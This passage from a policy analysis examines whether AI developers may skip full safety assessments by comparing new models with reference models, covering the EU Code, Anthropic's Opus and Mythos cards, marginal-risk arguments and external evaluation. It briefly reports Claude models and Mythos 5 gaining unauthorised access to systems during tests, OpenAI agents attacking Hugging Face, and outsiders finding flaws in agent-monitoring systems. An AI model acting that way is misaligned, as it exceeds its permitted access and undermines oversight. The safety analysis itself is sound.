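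Anthropic combined the two comparisons, arguing that Opus 4.8 did not significantly increase the risk from misalignment because it was less capable than Mythos Preview and better aligned than Opus 4.7. The argument from comparison requires a single reference model that satisfies every premise, so Anthropic's reasoning does not qualify. Opus 4.8 is more capable than Opus 4.7, which had many users, and has more users than Mythos Preview, which had few. Neither earlier assessment covered that combination.

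Anthropic did account for the wider access, in different ways for different risks. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview examined six ways a misaligned model could cause harm, mostly from inside the company, such as by sabotaging safety research or planting back doors in code. It left out harm through outside customers because the model was not on general release. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) had listed two ways a model could cause harm through outside customers, by undermining research at other AI developers or by undermining decisions in major governments.

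The Opus 4.8 card analyzes both risks. Anthropic expected little harm because the model showed no consistent goals that would lead it to attempt sabotage, and because governments tend to adopt new technology cautiously. It described its monitoring of outside customers as a weak protection, since it sees much less of their use than of its own. It cited "a few very lightweight assessments" to support its view that the model would behave no differently in these settings. It also argued that the improvement over Opus 4.7 was too small to raise either risk significantly. The card therefore addresses the change in access, but with much less evidence than Anthropic had for the risks inside the company.

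In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic judged that the risk from new chemical and biological weapons would remain low, with substantial uncertainty, even if it released the model to everyone. Mythos Preview is a reasonable reference on this risk for a model on general release, because Anthropic assessed wider access than it allowed. Other developers could also assess each reference model under the widest release they plan for any later model.

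Mythos Preview can't serve as a reference for cyber risk in this way. Anthropic withheld it from the public largely because of its cyber skills, although the Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction. A model with weaker cyber skills may still be too dangerous for general release.

Anthropic therefore tested the cyber skills of Opus 4.8 directly, with and without its filters. In one test, a model had to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Without filters, Opus 4.8 fully succeeded in 8.8% of trials, compared with 70.8% for Mythos Preview and 1.2% for Opus 4.7. With filters, neither Opus model made any progress. The filters were less effective in a test of finding and exploiting unknown flaws in open-source software, where Opus 4.8 gained a limited ability to corrupt a program's memory in 18.1% of cases without filters and 4.9% with them. These results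 support the release better than a comparison with Mythos Preview could, because they cover the model with its filters, as the public would use it.

### Opus 5 against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

By the time of Opus 5, in July 2026, Anthropic had a generally available reference model, Claude Fable 5. Its system card also described Claude Mythos 5, which had some safeguards lifted and was available only to trusted partners. When Anthropic assessed Fable 5, it took account of the new ways in which a generally available model could cause harm, so comparing Opus 5 with Fable 5 largely avoids the problem with access.

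The premise about capability was now harder to defend because Opus 5 was close to the frontier. For Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model released on 30 June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) could simply state that the model did not advance the frontier. Opus 5 scored 162.1 on Anthropic's capability index, nominally the highest score so far, against 161.3 for Mythos 5, though the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost completely. Opus 5 also scored higher than Mythos 5 on the virology questions, 0.59 against 0.56, and matched or beat it at predicting which modified virus shells would assemble correctly.

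Anthropic nevertheless ranked Opus 5 below Mythos 5 for new biological weapons, and again omitted red-teaming and uplift trials. It based the ranking on a small trial that gave a model 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle protein but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 made two attempts at different effort settings, producing 17 unranked designs in one and none in the other. In the attempt that produced none, it stopped responding for the last eight hours. Anthropic thought the model spent too much time checking its own work.

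Zvi Mowshowitz rejected this reasoning in *Claude Opus 5*. He argued that what matters is what a skilled user can get from the model, and that no such user would let it sit idle for eight hours of an expensive experiment without trying to fix the problem. His objection is strong. Anthropic ran the trial three times on an early version of Opus 5, so better instructions might well have changed the result. The trial does show that short tests can miss weaknesses in long projects, but it is weak evidence for ranking two models that were otherwise about equal. Anthropic used that ranking to justify doing without human testers.

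Anthropic was more careful about automated AI research. Because Opus 5 had matched Mythos 5, Anthropic reassessed the question instead of simply carrying over the earlier conclusions. Based on its staff's daily use of Opus 5 and internal measures of productivity, it concluded that the model could not replace its researchers and that AI was not doubling the pace of its progress.

Opus 5 also had one weaker mitigation than Fable 5. The filters on Fable 5 blocked requests to find vulnerabilities in source code, but Anthropic allowed such requests on Opus 5 so that customers could write safer software. It still blocked searches for flaws in compiled programs, which attackers need more often. Anthropic could defend the change by pointing out that Opus 5 was less skilled at attacks than Mythos 5. In a test on the engine behind the Chrome browser, Opus 5 produced 99 complete exploits and Mythos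 5 produced 132. But Opus 4.8 had produced only 2, and Mythos 5 was available only to trusted partners. The case for the change depends on its value to defenders, which a comparison of risks does not measure.

### Why the misalignment rating rose

Anthropic kept the misalignment rating for Opus 5 at "very low" because the model was no more capable overall than the reference model, Fable 5, and showed no more concerning behaviour. In a June copy of the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the risk "remains" low, but in a July copy it wrote that the risk remains very low. The June wording was probably a mistake, since Anthropic had already rated Mythos Preview "very low".

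Three weeks after releasing Opus 5, Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in its August 2026 Risk Report. It repeated the new rating in the September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company raised the rating even though it believed its arguments probably still supported "very low".

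Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the incidents. On 30 July the company reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, after a setup mistake gave them internet access. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests. In all four cases, the testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. In August, Anthropic also found an incident from January involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

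By this account, Anthropic raised the rating because it had become less sure of what it knew about its models in general, not because of a new test of Opus 5. This uncertainty extended to Mythos 5, one of the references for Opus 5. A comparison made in July could not have protected Opus 5 from the change, because the comparison depended on earlier assessments that had themselves become less certain.

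According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons after it disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters that it had previously missed. If two models share a filter with such a gap, their mitigations are equally strong, but comparing them does not reveal that both have less protection than the developer believes.

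## The case for comparing with models already on the market

Anthropic's comparisons required the reference model to have acceptable risks. Supporters of a different approach drop that requirement and think a developer should consider only a new model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. In their view, if the added risk is small, the model needs few extra measures, even if nobody ever found the existing models safe.

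Suppose anyone can download a model that writes convincing scam emails in forty languages. A company that withholds a similar model protects almost nobody, because scammers can use the one already available.

### Origins in the debate on open-weight models

This approach became prominent in the dispute over open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Once such a model is released, its developers cannot recall it, see how people use it or stop users from removing the safeguards. Critics feared that these models would help people build biological weapons, while defenders replied that much of the information was already on the internet. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, the 2024 proceedings of a meeting at Columbia, describes an early policy brief that invited practitioners to compare the risks of open models with those of closed models or older technologies.

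Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned this suggestion into a six-step method in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. The analyst describes (1) the threat and who would carry it out, (2) the risk that exists without open models, (3) the existing defences, (4) the evidence that open models add to the risk, (5) how easy it is to defend against the added risk, and (6) the remaining uncertainties. The researchers checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. They concluded that the studies had not shown an increase in risk, but not that the risks were low.

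In one of their own examples, the automated search for software flaws, they judged that open models added little risk, because attackers had used other automated tools for years and defenders could use open models too. In another, fake sexual images of real people, they found a considerable marginal risk. Image editors had long made such pictures possible, but open models let people without any skill produce them and could be adapted to depict a particular person.

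The result for software flaws applied to the models of early 2024. Two years later, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, largely because of its cyber skills. A finding of low marginal risk can therefore go out of date quickly, and Kapoor and colleagues expected the risk to change as models and defences improved. They also cautioned that their method was not enough on its own to decide whether to release a model, since it did not weigh risks against benefits or cover dangers nobody had yet thought of.

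According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), an open model that merely replicates cheap and accessible capabilities adds minimal risk. However, the framework also warns that a comparison at release does not establish how much harm may follow, because users can later retrain the model and weaken its protections. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes a similar comparison in Meta's policy, which defined its danger thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. On that wording, a capability that other models already provide would not count.

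### A model judged acceptable and a model that merely exists

Under the European test, the new model's risk must be no higher than that of the reference model, which in turn must be acceptable. A marginal-risk analysis has no such upper limit. If H stands for the expected harm in the world, the marginal risk is

H(with the new model) − H(without it).

A new model can add little risk even when the total risk, with or without it, is very large. If existing models contribute to 1,000 serious cyberattacks a year and a new one would add five, the increase is relatively small, but that does not make 1,005 attacks acceptable.

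The same model can therefore pass one test and fail the other. In a hypothetical example, a developer's new model scores 65 on a cyber benchmark, and the developer's earlier model, which has completed the full assessment, scores 50. A competitor's downloadable model scores 70, and criminals have already used it to attack hospitals.

| Comparison with the developer's assessed model | Comparison with the competitor's downloadable model |
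|---|---|
| The earlier model scores 50, and its risks are acceptable | The competitor's model scores 70, and nobody has shown its risks to be acceptable |
| The new model scores 15 points higher | The new model scores 5 points lower |
| **Fails:** the new model may be more dangerous than anything the developer has assessed | **Passes:** attackers can already use a stronger model |

The developer could not use the competitor's model as its safe reference, because the attacks on hospitals disqualify that model under the Code.

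Even the pass in the right-hand column depends on how easily people can use the competitor's model, which benchmark scores don't measure. Running a large downloadable model takes expertise and expensive hardware. If the new model is a cheap app that works on any phone, it could give the same capability to many people who could not have installed the other one.

### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI used both kinds of comparison before it released its gpt-oss open-weight models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) investigated how dangerous the larger of the two models could become in the hands of an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. The model refused harmful requests, but an attacker could train it not to, so the researchers trained it further to remove its refusals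 and improve its skills in biology and hacking.

OpenAI compared the result with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with its own closed model o3, which it had judged to be below its "High" capability threshold in both areas. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

The biology tests measured whether the models could find mistakes in laboratory procedures, troubleshoot failed experiments, supply practical knowledge that experts rarely write down, and answer questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. On OpenAI's four tests, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on practical knowledge and did worse on the other three. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, helped run four more. On these, gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points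 higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

The retrained gpt-oss was generally the strongest of the open models in biology, though often by a small margin. It was comparable to Kimi K2 on practical knowledge and slightly better than DeepSeek at finding errors in procedures. On a new troubleshooting test, however, both the retrained and the original gpt-oss were significantly better than all three competitors. On most tests of the original model without browsing, another open model already scored at or near its level.

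The researchers tested cybersecurity skills with hacking competition problems and five simulated computer networks. The extra training improved results on professional-level problems only slightly, within the margin of error. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. None of the models, including o3, completed an attack on any of the simulated networks without hints. They usually failed for general reasons, such as poor time management and giving up too soon, and training in hacking did little to correct these problems.

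Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability but did not substantially advance the frontier. Their findings, along with OpenAI's wider risk process, contributed to the decision to release the models. The Code's test would have been stricter about the troubleshooting result. If the reference model had been one of the open competitors, a single score clearly above that model's would have failed the benchmark condition, unless OpenAI could show that the gain was minor and did not matter.

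The comparison with the other open models probably overstated what gpt-oss added, because the researchers did not retrain those models in the same way. The comparison with o3 may have understated it, because the biology tests used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what attackers could get by evading the public version's safeguards. If those safeguards worked better than the researchers assumed, the public could get less from o3 than the comparison implied.

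The study also only partly supports relying on marginal risk. It found that gpt-oss was no stronger overall than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below the High danger threshold. OpenAI therefore did not have to decide whether to release a model that exceeded the threshold but was no worse than its competitors. That decision would have been the real test of the marginal-risk approach. Wallace and colleagues thought even small open models might reach the High threshold if capabilities kept growing at a similar pace.

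### The security exemption in the Code

The Code itself relies on marginal risk in Commitment 6, which covers security. In the text published by the Future of Life Institute, this commitment exempts any model with capabilities "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that people can download. Unlike the exemptions for similarly safe models, this one removes a duty to protect the model.

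The Code normally requires a developer to say which attackers its security is meant to stop, including insiders and outside groups. It describes such an outside group as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to one million euros on a single operation. The developer must then put suitable defences in place and keep them until it publishes the model's parameters or securely deletes them. The Code requires none of this for an exempt model.

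Commitment 6 does not require anyone to have assessed the downloadable model, or the developer claiming the exemption to know it in detail. It also specifies no benchmarks or safety margin. It is stricter than the test in Appendix 2 in one respect, because the protected model must be inferior to the downloadable one, not just equal to it. But it has no rule for a model that is weaker in general and stronger in one dangerous field. A cautious reading would deny such a model the exemption, since a thief may want it for that field.

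The exemption is easier to justify for misuse by thieves than for loss of control. It compares only the models' capabilities, but a model that tends to copy itself to other computers could cause trouble even if a more capable and better-behaved model is free to download. The developer must still implement safety mitigations under a separate commitment, which might cover this danger, but it would no longer have to provide the specific protections against unauthorised access.

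### Competitor clauses in company frameworks

Some companies also reserve the right to relax their own rules in response to a competitor's actions. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to lower the safeguards it requires in an area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also find that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

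The clause drew criticism when it appeared (Fortune, 2025). Its conditions offer some protection, especially the one on overall risk. The requirement to remain more protective than the competitor offers less, because it is easy to meet when the competitor has almost no safeguards.

OpenAI can also take competitors into account without invoking the clause. When its internal safety advisers decide whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, OpenAI has them consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. The framework does not require OpenAI to acknowledge this ordinary judgement publicly, as it does when the clause is invoked, so outsiders might never learn how much a competitor's release influenced it.

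In August 2026, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would develop the framework further. It had also written a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the EU. Under it, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels unless added mitigations sufficiently reduce them. This matters in the EU because the AI Office accepts marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances.

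Anthropic considers competitors' models when deciding whether to stop development at all. Its earlier policy committed it to pause training or delay release if a model's abilities outgrew its protections, but it dropped this commitment in version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, the company said it would not stop developing a model it classified as dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. Firstpost reported that Anthropic attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

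Zvi Mowshowitz wrote of version 3.0 that Anthropic had basically given up hard barriers to release and would rely on arguments that seemed reasonable to the company. He noted elsewhere that its new Risk Reports should be candid about models that pose a serious risk in absolute terms but add little to the risk from models competitors have already released. Readers could then at least see the total risk, even when Anthropic does not treat it as a reason to stop.

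### How small additions accumulate

The main objection to relying on marginal risk is that many small additions can make a large one. Suppose each new model may exceed the best available model by at most 2 points on a dangerous skill. If the best model scores 40 today, then after n releases the best score can be as high as

40 + 2n.

Ten releases that each add 2 points could raise the highest score on the market from 40 to 60. If 60 is the level at which a novice could carry out a serious attack, the market would have reached it even though no single release added more than 2 points. Wallace and colleagues warned of this in the gpt-oss study and advised developers of open models to consider absolute risk as well.

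Safeguards can decline in a similar way. If every company may relax its protections to just above those of the least careful competitor, that competitor effectively sets the standard for all of them. Under the Code's Commitment 6, releasing a stronger downloadable model can also remove the security duty from every weaker model at once, even though those models haven't changed.

One remedy is to keep the baseline fixed. METR found that OpenAI measured help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind compared it with a world without generative AI. With a fixed baseline, the tenth release in the example is measured as 20 points above the starting point rather than 2 points above the ninth. A fixed baseline helps a company recognise that a model is dangerous, but it does not determine how the company responds. OpenAI, for example, classifies a model against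 the 2021 baseline but can still consider competitors' current models when choosing safeguards.

Defenders of the marginal-risk approach reply that refusing one release does not remove the models already available. This argument is strong when the existing model is downloadable, because nobody can take back the copies. It is weaker when the model runs only on a competitor's servers, because the competitor can still add filters or withdraw it, and a regulator may be able to require this. A developer that assumes the current danger is permanent may help to prolong it. The argument also does not apply to a developer whose model is the first to reach a dangerous level.

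Holding back a model also has drawbacks. Kapoor and colleagues argued that open models support research, competition and outside scrutiny. Defenders also need capable models to find flaws in their own software. A developer that holds back a model adding almost no risk gives up these benefits for very little safety. It may also lose customers to a less careful company, though this is worse for society only if that company's models do more harm.

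Companies sometimes delay releases for safety despite these disadvantages. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its stricter requirements slowed its releases, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety standards. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its policy on competitors did not prevent the pause. But other companies can still release models during a voluntary pause, and under a marginal-risk test those models would be part of the baseline when the pause ends.

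## The case for assessing every model in full

Comparison with the market lets a developer rely on a model that nobody has found safe. The European test is stricter about the reference model, but it still allows a new model less scrutiny because of what the developer knows about another one. Supporters of the most demanding view reject any such relief. They want every new model that poses systemic risk to go through the full assessment, including tests by independent external evaluators. They can argue that a developer only learns whether two models are alike by doing most of that assessment, and that missing a danger is far worse than running an unnecessary test. They can also point out that the company making the comparison saves money if it finds the models similar.

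### What a developer must know before it can compare

A developer that says its new model opens no new path to harm is making a claim about everything the model might do. The developer can retest the paths it described for the reference model, but those tests may not reveal new ones. Skilled people have to work with the new model without a fixed script to find those, which takes much of the time that comparison is supposed to save.

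Two conditions of the European test also depend on what the developer foresees or knows, so they are easier to meet for a developer that investigates less. For example, a developer that never lets several copies of a model work together will know of no difference in how they cooperate.

This argument is weaker against the Code than against the comparisons companies make under their own policies. Under the Code, the developer must still run its own open-ended tests, and the main step it can skip is the outside evaluation. Supporters of full assessment can reply that outsiders are the most likely to think of a scenario the developer missed. Under its own policy, Anthropic held no expert red-teaming sessions for Claude Opus 4.8 because the model did not exceed Mythos Preview, although experts might have found a danger that the automated tests did not measure.

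### Unequal costs of error

A developer that fully assesses a harmless model wastes some money and a few weeks. If it skips the assessment of a model with a hidden danger, other people may be harmed, and some of the harm may be permanent. The Code's recitals, as published by the Future of Life Institute, stress the precautionary principle for risks where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment.

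A simple calculation shows how far this argument goes. Let C be the cost of the assessment, L the loss from a hidden problem, and d the chance that the assessment finds the problem in time to prevent the loss. If p is the chance that the model has such a problem, the assessment pays for itself when

p × d × L > C, or p > C / (d × L).

Suppose, for illustration, that an assessment costs 2 million euros and has a 50% chance of catching a problem that would cost 10 billion. The assessment is worth its cost if the probability that the model has such a problem is above 0.04%, or one in 2,500. The developer would therefore have to be more than 99.96% sure that the model has no such problem to justify skipping the assessment.

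The threshold rises quickly if the loss is smaller or the assessment weaker. In each case below, the assessment still costs 2 million euros.

| Loss from the hidden problem | Threshold if the assessment catches half of such problems | Threshold if it catches one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion euros | 0.04% | 0.2% |
| 1 billion euros | 0.4% | 2% |
| 100 million euros | 4% | 20% |
| 10 million euros | 40% | Never pays |

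The argument is therefore strong for pandemics and attacks on power grids, and weak for ordinary product faults. It also needs two corrections. First, d should include only what a full assessment adds to a quick comparison. If the comparison would catch 40% of problems and the full assessment 50%, the gain is 10 percentage points, and the right-hand column applies. Second, the cost should include delay. If waiting eight weeks costs another 50 million euros, the threshold for a loss of 10 billion euros rises from 0.04% to about 1%.

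Nobody knows p this precisely. For a small model it might be 0.01% or 1%, and the decision depends on which is right. Supporters of full assessment see this uncertainty as a reason to test. Opponents can reply that the formula justifies almost any test if the imagined loss is large enough. For a loss of a trillion euros, the threshold is 0.0004%, and no developer could show that a model's risk is that low, even with a full assessment.

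The developer also has less reason than the public to want an assessment, because it pays the whole cost but would bear only part of the loss. If it expected to pay 100 million of the 10 billion euros, the assessment would be worth its cost to the developer only if the chance of a problem were above 4%, a hundred times the threshold for society. A developer that put the chance at 1% would then expect to save money by skipping an assessment that the public would want. Fines and lawsuits narrow this gap, but a developer acting in its own interest will still test too little.

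### Who can check a claim of similarity

The same developer chooses the reference model, the benchmarks and the margin of error, and then claims the exemption. It can make each choice in good faith and still favour its own model. If it can pick one of three reference models and five of ten suitable benchmarks, it has 756 possible comparisons to choose from. The Code limits this freedom, since a developer that has seen its model score higher than the reference model on another test knows of a difference and can't simply ignore it. But an outsider who sees only the final comparison can't tell what the developer left out.

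The AI Office is in a better position because it receives the developer's justification in the Model Report, without redactions unless national security law requires them. It can also ask for more samples from the tests. The developer must keep track of its key decisions and be able to explain its choice of methods on request. An official could therefore find out why the developer chose one reference model over another, but only by asking.

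A successful claim can remove both the external evaluation and the published summary, so outside evaluators and the public may never learn that the developer made the claim. The number of published claims is therefore a poor measure of how often companies rely on Appendix 2.

Outsiders can find weaknesses in a developer's argument just by reading it. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report, in which the company argued that catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research was very low. Anthropic based this partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative and overlooked the possibility of AI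 greatly speeding up research before fully automating it.

METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests. A developer can therefore reach the right answer with an inadequate argument, and any later comparison with the same model would rely on that argument.

### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

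Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office was very cooperative until its enforcement powers took effect. In its first formal requests, the Office asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

Mondaq reported that some of these requests covered external evaluations, so a company that had gone without them would have to explain why. The Office may therefore already have received claims under Appendix 2. If the answers are insufficient, the Office can conduct its own evaluation of a model. In dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), EU technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies she did not identify. She also saw a clear danger that companies under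 competitive pressure would release products they had not tested enough.

In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail. According to Uuk, it wanted to know how many safety incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. These questions are more about incidents than about how similar models are, but a model could lose its reference status because of the answers.

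etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also building secure test environments so that it does not have to rely on companies' statements alone. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* describes a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and a confidential tool for whistleblowers, which the Commission can also draw on. Whether this is enough depends largely on staff. In July 2025 the chairs who drafted the safety chapter backed a proposal to enlarge the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. In an open letter that Uuk summarised in November 2026, several civil society groups, researchers and members of the European Parliament still complained that the most demanding duties rested on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify evaluation results.

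### Models released without a safety report

Two releases from 2025, before the Code existed, show what can happen when a company decides for itself whether and when to report. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. Its head of safety systems later added that GPT-4.1 did not surpass o3 in intelligence. This argument from comparison may well have been correct, but OpenAI did not publish o3's system card until two days after GPT-4.1 went on sale, so at first outsiders had no safety report on either model.

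Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. Google called the first release experimental and said it had tested the model internally. The experimental label made little difference to the risk, since the public could already use the model.

A company that released such a model in the EU today would have to send the AI Office a Model Report if the model posed systemic risk. Because the Code sometimes allows extra time, the full report could come almost as late as Google's did. The public has gained less, because the Code doesn't require a published summary for a similarly safe model. California's frontier AI law, as enacted in 2025, by contrast requires developers to publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model.

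### What outside evaluators have found

Outside testers have repeatedly found weaknesses that companies had missed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how a US government team found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites for its user, even though OpenAI had already tested it. The team at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with another technique into an attack that worked about half the time.

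Outsiders have also found weaknesses in the systems that companies use to monitor their own AI agents. According to METR, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring in early 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, where one of its employees and someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, also found a number of vulnerabilities.

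These cases are good evidence that companies overlook things, but weaker evidence for assessing every model in full. The testers examined leading products and monitoring systems, not small models that a developer had cleared by comparison. The cases therefore don't show how often an outside evaluation of a weaker model would find something serious (p in the calculation above).

Outside testing has also varied widely in quality. The Future of Life Institute compared companies' 2025 practice with the Code's requirements and found no mention of external testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. OpenAI named many evaluators for GPT-5, but none had more than three weeks of continuous access before release, less than the Code's example of 20 business days. Google DeepMind allowed up to five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro but did not name its evaluators, and its own staff rated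 the severity of the findings and wrote the reports. By July 2026, the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly for its external testing, but found that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits.

### The reply from those who favour comparison

Defenders of comparison can accept all of this and still object that there are too few evaluators. As of early November, METR's list of updates for 2026 included summaries of two pre-release evaluations, of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic alone released more than half a dozen models between April and September. METR has raised commitments of about $71 million, which may ease the shortage, but training specialists in biological weapons takes longer than raising the money to hire them.

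The calculation about unequal costs shows that an assessment can be worth doing, but not that it is the best use of the assessors' time. Suppose a team can examine either a flagship model thoroughly or the flagship and seven smaller models superficially. A thorough examination has a 50% chance of finding a hidden problem if there is one, and a superficial examination has a 10% chance. The flagship has a 5% chance of having such a problem, and each smaller model has a 0.2% chance. On average, the team will find 0.025 problems if it examines only the flagship and about 0.006, a quarter as many, if it examines all eight.

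This reply assumes that the developer knows the smaller models are safer. If each model had a 3% chance of a hidden problem, the team would do slightly better to spread its time across all of them. Supporters of full assessment would add that the number of evaluators is not fixed, and that a firm legal requirement would give people a reason to enter the field.

Defenders of comparison also fear that full assessments would become a formality. An evaluator who examines a tenth similar model and expects to find nothing may run the standard tests and copy the previous report. The result would look like a full assessment without being one, and the AI Office might trust it more than an openly limited comparison. Little direct evidence shows how often this happens in AI, but the concern is reasonable. A security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers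 employee-level access to assess AI risks* described a similar problem in audits of large computer networks, where two auditors find real faults in the areas they have time to reach and learn little about the rest.

### Embedded evaluators and required audits

Several proposals from 2026 would give outsiders more insight without a separate full assessment of every model. The most prominent is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside a company with much the same access as an employee. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to this in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it.

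*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on the developer's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. This criticism applies to full assessment as well as to comparison, since a developer could thoroughly test each finished model and still miss what happens during training.

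Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but judged that the terms fell short of Altman's promise. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine four claims, including that training did not encourage the models to work secretly against the company. They may publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently.

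Critics thought the access was too narrow. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet, that assessors could ask to speak to more employees, and that it expected to deepen the relationships.

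The companies also choose their evaluators and negotiate the terms. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cited people familiar with the talks who said that in early October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by evaluators new to the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* noted that Anthropic pays its first embedded evaluator, Accenture, and already runs a joint business group with it. An evaluator with other business at stake might hesitate to dispute a client's profitable claim that its new model is similar to the reference model.

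METR tried another arrangement for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during a fixed month, with access to each company's most capable internal models. An evaluator that works to a fixed schedule does not have to start again with every release, and no developer can avoid assessment by calling a new model similar to an old one. However, a model released just after the assessment might go unexamined for months.

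All of these arrangements are voluntary, including the White House accord of September 2026, in which companies pledged to use independent auditors or evaluators. California's law requires large developers to disclose how far they involved outside evaluators, but as enacted it does not require them to involve any. The Code comes closer to requiring an audit, but its exemption applies where a developer claims similarity.

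The EU could keep that exemption and still require an outsider to review the comparison. The reviewer would ask why the developer chose its reference model, see the benchmark results the developer left out, and check whether the developer set its margin before or after knowing the scores. This would probably take days instead of weeks. It would give the AI Office an independent opinion on the choices a developer can most easily make in its own favour, but it would not uncover a danger that nobody had tested for.

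## Whether quick benchmarks can show that risk has not risen

Supporters and opponents of lighter scrutiny disagree about how much quick benchmarks can prove. The European test requires a new model to score no higher than its reference, within a negligible margin of error. Anthropic relied on similar scores when it omitted human trials for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Such a comparison can mislead if the scores are too imprecise to reveal a real improvement or if they measure something other than the danger.

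### Finding no difference and showing that any difference is small

Suppose two models each answer 60% of 200 independent questions correctly. They may still differ in skill, because another 200 questions on the same subject would have produced slightly different scores. The standard error measures this uncertainty. For a share p of correct answers to n questions, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), or 3.5 points here. For the difference between two models, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives

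standard error of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²),

where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two scores. The result is 4.9 points. To find the largest true rise that the data leave open at one-sided 95% confidence, the developer multiplies this by 1.645 and gets about 8 points. Two identical scores are therefore compatible with a new model that is really 8 points better.

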